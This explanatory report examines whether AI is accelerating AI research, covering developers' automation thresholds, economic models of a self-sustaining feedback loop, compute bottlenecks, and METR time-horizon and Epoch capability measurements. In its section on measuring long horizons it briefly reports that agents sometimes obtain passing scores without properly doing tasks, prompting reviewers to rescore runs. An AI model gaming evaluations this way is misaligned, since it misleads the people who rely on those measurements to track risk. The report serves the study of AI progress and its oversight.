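According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic reports on contributors' productivity, the role of AI in development and its ability to intervene in what AI agents do. OpenAI reports on similar subjects, including the pace of experiments and how often agents need human help with tasks of different lengths. But each company chooses its own measures, so their reports are difficult to compare. Neither has said what values of those measures would make it limit automation.

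### The developers' own thresholds

The companies have thresholds for what their models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Its threshold for AI research is met if either of two conditions holds.

One condition is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The models only need to be able to do this, so the company could meet the condition while still employing every researcher.

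The other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated AI research. Anthropic would have to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to causes such as more staff or compute. Finally, continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

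The policy defines doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would then mean an 81-fold gain in a year, because the ninefold gain would happen twice. An 18-fold gain, which is twice ninefold, would be only 1.3 times the baseline rate of progress.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold concerns the rate of progress in AI, not the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity might increase the rate of progress by much less if experiments or training runs held the researchers back.

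OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. As Chan and colleagues quote it, the High level means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024. This level measures how much AI helps people, so OpenAI could reach it long before the overall pace of progress doubled.

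The Critical level is far more demanding. The framework's April 2025 version defines it as fully automated AI research. A model would meet this definition if it were a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

All these thresholds require judgement, most of it by the companies themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating entry-level research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

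### How the baseline and the word "sustained" change the verdict

Anthropic's earlier test was whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. For example, a capability index might have risen by an average of 6 points a year in that period, but by 10 points a year over its fastest three generations of models. A rise of 14 points a year now would meet the old test, because it is more than twice the average. The current test requires at least 20 points a year, twice the rate over those three generations.

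Anthropic must also estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. If it had bought far more chips, it might have expected 12 points a year even without that help, and the threshold would rise to 24. Outsiders can see neither the private models nor the reasoning behind such an estimate. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is close enough to the threshold that these choices could decide whether it has been met.

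A moving baseline can also hide an acceleration. If a company compares each year with the year before, and progress speeds up by 40 per cent every year, it will never report a doubling, even though progress after three years would be about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline avoids this problem, although memories of how people worked in 2024 will become less reliable.

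The other difficulty is how long an acceleration has to last. Anthropic's threshold does not use the word "sustained" and gives no minimum length for the acceleration, although it requires several generations of evidence for the baseline. Because the threshold includes progress that Anthropic expects, the company could declare it met early. OpenAI's speed test for Critical requires the acceleration to last several months.

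The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe are a good reason to wait. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's training compute, and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, an improvement of about 1.8 times. Another tenfold gain in the same process lowers the total only to 50.5. A test that covered only the first few months would show a dramatic acceleration but miss that it nearly stopped afterwards.

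But waiting is risky if the acceleration is real. At five times the pace of 2024, a three-month wait would allow 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone confirmed what was happening. A company could reduce this risk by setting two thresholds, so that a short burst of acceleration leads to closer monitoring and a longer one to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy says the company may find it sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

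### The indicators against the four tests

These ratings are judgements based on the strengths and weaknesses above. They assume that companies continue to keep most research data private.

| Type | Indicator | Does it move early? | Does it tell the views apart? | Is it hard to game? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Time horizons and other broad tests | Yes | Weakly, since progress fits several views | Partly, because test material can leak into training | Yes, for released models |
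| Capability | AI research benchmarks | Yes, but tests of the top rungs may come late | Partly, if they cover ideas and strategy as well as coding | Partly, for the same reason | Yes for public tests, no for private ones |
| Company | Growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to research effort | No, it shows an acceleration under way | Yes, it bears directly on whether the loop can sustain itself | Partly, since the baseline affects the result | Only through rough estimates |
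| Company | Division of research spending | Sometimes | Partly, especially with evidence on compute shortages | Fairly, if auditors check the categories | Only in broad outline |
| Company | AI's share of technical advances | Sometimes | Partly, because a large share need not speed up progress much | No, unless companies report the size of each gain | No |
| Deployment | Gap between internal and public models | Sometimes | Yes, a growing gap supports the research-first view | No, companies control the information | Only if companies disclose it |
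| Deployment | Use of AI linked to firms' output | Yes, if the economy changes first | Yes, if its timing is compared with that of research | Fairly, if the data cover many firms | Partly |
| Economic | AI companies' revenue | Yes, if the economy changes first | Weakly, since sales could fund either kind of acceleration | Fairly, where auditors check the accounts | Yes, but not often |
| Economic | GDP growth and interest rates | Growth is late, but interest rates could move early if investors look ahead | Partly, since ordinary growth fits both a hidden explosion and no explosion | Yes | Yes |

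## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that AI helps to improve AI. They disagree about whether each improvement helps enough to make the next one arrive sooner, even though it will be harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for how these two effects combine, and most recent estimates of the feedback loop start from it.

### The Jones model of research

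Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links argument, published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In it, the speed of discovery depends on how many people do research and on how much they already know. Applied to AI, the equation is

speed of discovery = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. The constant δ sets how much one researcher finds. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy ideas run out.

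Suppose the number of researchers stays constant and efficiency takes a year to double for the first time. The time each later doubling takes depends on the elasticity of discovery with respect to existing efficiency, which is 1 − β in this equation.

| Elasticity | Time taken by the first four doublings | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 and 34 months | Fading growth |
| 1 | 12 months each | Steady growth |
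| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | Accelerating growth |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in traditional industries. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find a value below 1 when AI does not contribute to the research. An explosion therefore needs something that adds research effort as efficiency rises.

In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. Ord shows that this result depends on treating progress as smooth. Real improvements come in steps, because each new model has to be built before it can help with the next. If each cycle of the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and efficiency never becomes infinite. But growth can still be faster than exponential. Even a loop that settled at one doubling a month would raise efficiency about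 4,000-fold in a year, which would be an intelligence explosion by all but the strictest definition.

### Adding AI to the equation

Cunningham and colleagues add two links to the Jones model. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop then sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × research response × capability response > 1

- The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. In the Jones equation it equals λ/β.
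- The research response is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable.
- The capability response is the gain in capability from a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency.

Their product is the loop gain.

We can infer the return by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. Growing effort speeds up discovery, while harder problems slow it down. If efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, these two effects must have cancelled out, and the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β.

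Cunningham and colleagues estimate the capability response from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. The slope is about 6.5 ECI points per unit of natural log compute, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. They consider this the best measured of the three factors, though the estimate would be wrong if new algorithms help large models more than small ones.

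Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the research response (the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress) is the most uncertain relationship in the model.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop gain is then 1 × 6.5 × the research response, so it passes 1 when the research response exceeds about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

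They estimate the actual figure from two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies then did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, so they assume no uplift at that point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The loop gain is then a little under 0.6.

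The calculation is easy to criticise because it combines an uplift reported for one model with the score of another, and treats engineers' productivity as the productivity of research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues also think a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The table changes one input at a time. It calculates the gains with logarithms, which makes them slightly lower than multiplying the percentages would.

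| Change | Return to research | Rise in research effort per ECI point | Capability response | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9% | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.4 | 9% | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 1 | 4% | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| The fourfold uplift applies to only a third of research effort | 1 | 3% | 6.5 | 0.2 |
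| The whole uplift came from the last 8 points | 1 | 19% | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Capability responds a quarter less | 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Capability responds a quarter more | 1 | 9% | 8.1 | 0.7 |

Both growth rates for efficiency are published estimates, though they measure different parts of training. A twofold uplift is the top of the range METR found in a survey of technical workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If a third of research effort comes from staff, the gain is about 0.2. Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak implies a gain of 0.1 to 0.2, so this result is at the upper end of his range.

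The main reason to treat 9 per cent cautiously is the row on the last 8 points, which gives an average over more than a year, whereas the condition depends on what the next point will add. Early coding agents may have helped very little and recent ones a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, and they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also point to the rapid growth in OpenAI's use of compute for internal coding, which suggests that AI has become much more valuable in research. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself now but could become strong enough in the near future.

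The research response can also be estimated from spending. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that a one-point rise in ECI has the same effect as adding roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The resulting increase in research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. If that share is a fifth, one point adds 3 to 6 per cent to research effort, and the loop gain is between 0.2 and 0.4. Even at the top of that range, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers before the gain reached 1. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the studies used different tasks and earlier generations of models.

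METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. That conclusion is fair given the table, where plausible changes to a single input move the loop gain from 0.2 to 1.2.

### Estimates of the return to research

The return to research would matter even more if AI did all the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run is its compute multiplied by how efficiently the researchers use it, so a 1 per cent rise in efficiency gives the company 1 per cent more researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the Jones equation changes the exponent on *A* from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if this exponent is above 1, which happens when the return to research, λ/β, is greater than 1. Today's weaker loop needs a higher return, because a 1 per cent gain in efficiency still adds less than 1 per cent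 to research effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early attempt to estimate the return in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared rates of improvement in several fields with growth in the number of people working on them. For example, the typical algorithm in computer science improved by about 28 per cent a year on large problems over several decades. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests a return of about 4. They warned readers to take that estimate "with an especially large grain of salt".

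Most of the evidence concerns efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised their estimates to allow for other kinds of progress. Methods such as fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training, might as much as double the return, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while compute was growing, and an explosion in software alone would not have that growth. All of these adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself.

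*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this estimate with one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose figures Chan and colleagues also use.

| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
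| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of these ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, the most relevant of their estimates, lies entirely above 1, but it comes from a period when compute was growing fast. All the estimates also rely on a model that economists built for a research workforce that grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on one that doubles every few months.

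Tadepalli also objects that the Jones model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks. It distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

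An explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, as in Jones's weak-links argument. The company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks if only capability improves. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must be above 1. An explosion can happen in this model even though AI never takes over every task.

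Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given piece of work falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The estimate also depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks. On METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Together these figures give a capability return of 3.45.

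The capability figure is less certain than it looks because METR did not choose its tasks to represent the mix of work in a laboratory. If real research contains more very long tasks, each doubling automates less of it. With Tadepalli's most pessimistic value for this effect, and assuming that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the capability return falls to about 0.5.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs, a figure that Tadepalli says is not the probability of an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues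 disagree with Tadepalli about which link is weakest, but they also think efficiency is worth measuring and ask companies for data on it.

Neither model establishes how useful a very large number of AI researchers would be. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If AI research generally works like this, doubling the number of agents adds much less than historical data on human researchers suggest. But the agents' results come from a single run on one task, and better AI models may keep making progress for longer.

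### Whether research needs more compute

AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. How much a compute shortage would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute, just as extra drivers are useless without extra taxis. Clever researchers can make up for most of a shortage if the elasticity is well above 1.

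Suppose research depends equally on thinking and experimental compute, and AI increases the amount of thinking a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | about 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | about 30-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking could only double research effort. The loop might look strong at first, but as thinking became plentiful, the effect of adding more would shrink towards zero.

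*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies, based on how their use of labour and compute responded to changes in relative prices. The baseline model suggests that labour can easily replace compute. The alternative model, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models, gives an elasticity of about zero. The result therefore depends almost entirely on that assumption. The data on wages and research compute were also limited.

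Whether better software relieves a shortage of test runs depends partly on how large the tests must be. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 test runs a month and then finds a way to train models with half the compute. If small tests of a fixed size are good enough, it can now run 200. But if a useful test has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, and the company keeps using all its compute for that run, it can still run only 100.

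Forethought gives several reasons to expect that researchers can learn a lot from small tests. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, analyse each result more thoroughly and stop unpromising runs early. And companies could put more effort into methods such as fine-tuning and better prompts, which need fewer large experiments.

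The history of algorithms is less encouraging. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better pretraining methods have raised efficiency by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Past progress may therefore have come largely from methods that work only at large scale, as researchers found easy improvements each time more compute became available. If compute stopped growing, those easy improvements would run out. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping altogether once they needed more compute than the company had.

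Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they expected to have ever more compute and had little reason to look for anything else. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. This argument is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. Most of Forethought's workarounds are also plausible ideas whose effects nobody has measured. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill note that experts "disagree wildly" about how much a huge AI workforce would speed up progress.

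Training time could limit the feedback loop even if compute does not, because training a leading model takes months. Forethought argues that this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to cut a two-month run to a third of its length, about three weeks, and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. But the company would have to keep shortening its runs with every generation, and it could not use the same efficiency gains to improve its models.

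### When an acceleration stops or stays narrow

Growth spurts end when a loop's gain falls from above 1 to below it. In the earlier example, two necessary processes each use half of a company's training compute, and AI improves only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in that process raises total efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. Once the process is ten times as efficient, it accounts for only 9 per cent of the compute still needed, and a further 1 per cent improvement raises total efficiency by about 0.09 per cent. If the loop's gain was 2 at the start, it is now less than 0.4.

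Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early boosts in work that AI can check using few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller boosts in designing new model architectures, where checking takes many resources. A spurt of progress would then end with this second kind of work as the main obstacle, unless AI had learned to help with that too.

An acceleration can also continue without reaching the rest of the economy. Whether narrow capabilities accelerate depends only on the skills that improve algorithms, not on whether the same models are good at accounting or law. The condition for broad capabilities has an additional term, which measures whether the benefit they get from better algorithms is growing or shrinking. Suppose the total elasticity of discovery with respect to efficiency is 1.3, counting AI's help, so narrow progress accelerates. If the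 benefit to broad capabilities shrinks by 0.4 per cent with every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the total for broad capabilities is only 0.9, and their growth slows.

The benefit of more effective compute could shrink if practical work needs data that better algorithms cannot supply. There is little sign of this on general benchmarks, where capability has so far risen steadily with effective compute, but those benchmarks may not represent messy work well. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slow progress elsewhere. They add that a narrow system might discover something broadly useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

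### The loops through money

All of these calculations leave out the revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. In the full condition, the gains of the separate loops add up, and their total has to exceed 1:

algorithm loop + training compute and data loop + research compute loop > 1

The algorithm loop is the one in the calibration above. In the training compute and data loop, money buys inputs used directly to build better models. In the research compute loop, it buys experiments and AI researchers, which produce better algorithms.

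The algorithm loop contributes a little under 0.6, so the other two loops must contribute a little over 0.4 for the total to reach 1. The calibration's capability response of 6.5 also applies to training compute, so spending on training compute alone would make up the difference if each ECI point raised a company's budget by about 7 per cent. If compute also accounts for two thirds of research effort, the research loop contributes too, and a budget increase of about 4 per cent per point is enough. Both estimates assume that the company's compute grows in proportion to its budget.

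These percentages are low enough that money could determine whether the feedback loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but nobody has measured how much of that growth comes from better models. Investors also supply much of the money, based on their expectations. This calculation can use one company's budget, so this kind of acceleration might begin while AI's effect on the whole economy is still small.

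A loop that depends on construction would also be much slower than a software loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A company's budget cannot triple every year for long without becoming a large share of the economy. The money loops would then weaken, unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

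*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the strength of the loop from the speed of progress by using a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. To calculate it, the paper multiplies how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research by the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model. It then divides the result by how much harder the improvement has made further progress. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement than the one before.

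For example, suppose one step forward in AI could make research 3 per cent more productive, but a company's slow reviews waste half of the benefit, and the next step is 2 per cent harder. The reproduction number is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. If the company improves its reviews so that 80 per cent of the benefit survives, the number rises to 1.2. The company has crossed the threshold without a more capable model, so no benchmark would show the change.

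Even once the loop was amplifying itself, progress would not visibly speed up on a chart of capabilities straight away. In Burtsev's model, an improvement takes time to lead to better research, and each pass through the loop adds very little if the reproduction number is just above 1. With a delay of six months and the baseline pace of progress in Burtsev's scenarios, a reproduction number of 1.1 would make a small lead grow by less than 1 per cent a year.

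The reproduction number can be below 1 within every company but above 1 for the industry as a whole. If two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's published ideas and released models, the combined number is 1.1. An estimate based on one company's internal loop could therefore be too low.

Progress can be fast without self-amplification. In Burtsev's model, more staff and chips speed up research without changing the reproduction number. In one scenario the number never reaches 1, yet AI's help shortens the time to the model's marker for human-level AI from 24 years to about 21, and to its marker for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

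The equations of Cunningham and colleagues similarly imply that if staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing at a constant rate, and the loop gain *G* is below 1, efficiency will eventually grow at a constant rate too. That rate is 1/(1 − *G*) times what it would be without AI's help.

| Loop gain | Eventual rate of progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
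| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

A loop gain of 0.5 is enough to double the rate of algorithmic progress. If the gain gradually rises from 0.2 to 0.8, progress speeds up for years without the loop ever sustaining itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is therefore compatible with a loop gain well below 1, but also with a gain above 1 that has only recently started to have an effect.

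If a company stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would gradually fade with a gain of 0.5, but with a gain above 1 it would keep speeding up until the gain fell. No leading company is likely to stop buying chips to measure the gain, so researchers have to estimate it over several generations of models, subtracting the contribution of extra staff and compute each time.

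## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster

Estimating the loop gain over several generations of models requires measuring how capable each generation is. Outsiders mostly use two measures. METR's time horizon expresses a model's results on a set of tasks as a length of time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) expresses results on many benchmarks as a single score. Progress on both sped up around 2024. It is much less clear that the progress of public models sped up again in 2026, partly because time horizons no longer measure the best models well.

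### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR first times skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, whom it pays to do its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it defines the length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average would be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with tasks in software and AI research.

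A model then attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds. METR (2026) fits a curve to these results, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed about 70 per cent of the time on half-hour tasks and 30 per cent of the time on eight-hour ones.

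A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. The human testers were new to each project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an employee who knew the code would often need less time.

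### The series so far

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
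| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-tested older models on a larger set of tasks in January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, and the Opus 4.6 figure includes the correction. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

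People usually describe the trend by its doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 4.1 doublings a year, or 17-fold growth.

| Models included | Doubling time on the original tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time on the revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
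| From 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The trend is faster for recent models on both the old and the revised sets of tasks, but the choice of tasks greatly affects the estimated rate. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, its estimate of growth since 2024 rose from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. The revised trend from 2019 still uses the old estimates for the oldest models.

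Some of the speed-up may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models went through this easier range in the nine months between GPT-4o (May 2024), which had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This would make progress since 2024 look faster than it was. But it cannot explain the growth over the following year, when the horizon rose another twelvefold, from one hour to 12 hours.

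*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, offers another explanation. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The post predicted that growth would return to the older seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizeable fraction of the companies' compute. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed no sign of this slowdown, though METR has since struggled to measure more capable models.

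### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The revised suite has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It reckons that 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task it lists at 16 hours might take 4 hours or 64.

There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

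Results on short tasks can also distort estimates of long horizons. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve flatter. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the curve became steeper and the estimated 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results were now strictly better.

A flat curve also makes the horizon sensitive to cheating. Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task properly, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them. On the Opus 4.6 curve, the success rate is about 60 per cent on 6-hour tasks and 40 per cent on 24-hour ones. If rescoring lowered the rate by ten percentage points, the horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 6. Reviewers also have to decide what to conclude from a cheating run, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been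 able to do the task properly. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said the figures were not robust.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if every task took humans half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the trend.

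### Reliability

METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR initially estimated Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon was a record, but the 80 per cent horizon was about the same as for older models.

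The contrast made some readers suspect that noise had inflated the longer horizons. METR's later checks partly support this suspicion. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raises 80 per cent horizons by as much as 100 per cent, so the true gap between them is probably smaller. It is hard to infer near-perfect reliability from either horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

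In 2026, the 80 per cent horizon provided one test of whether progress had sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that Mythos Preview should reach about 6 hours at 80 per cent, which would amount to six months of progress in two. METR measured just over 3 hours, well short of that estimate.

### What the Epoch index adds

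The ECI covers more kinds of test than METR's suite, and Todd reports that it combines 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply each benchmark's scores rise as models improve, choosing the values that together best fit all the known scores. A simple average would be misleading, because few models have been tested on every benchmark and a score of 80 per cent on an easy one may be less impressive than 30 per cent on a hard one. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare a model tested only on the old ones with another tested only on the new.

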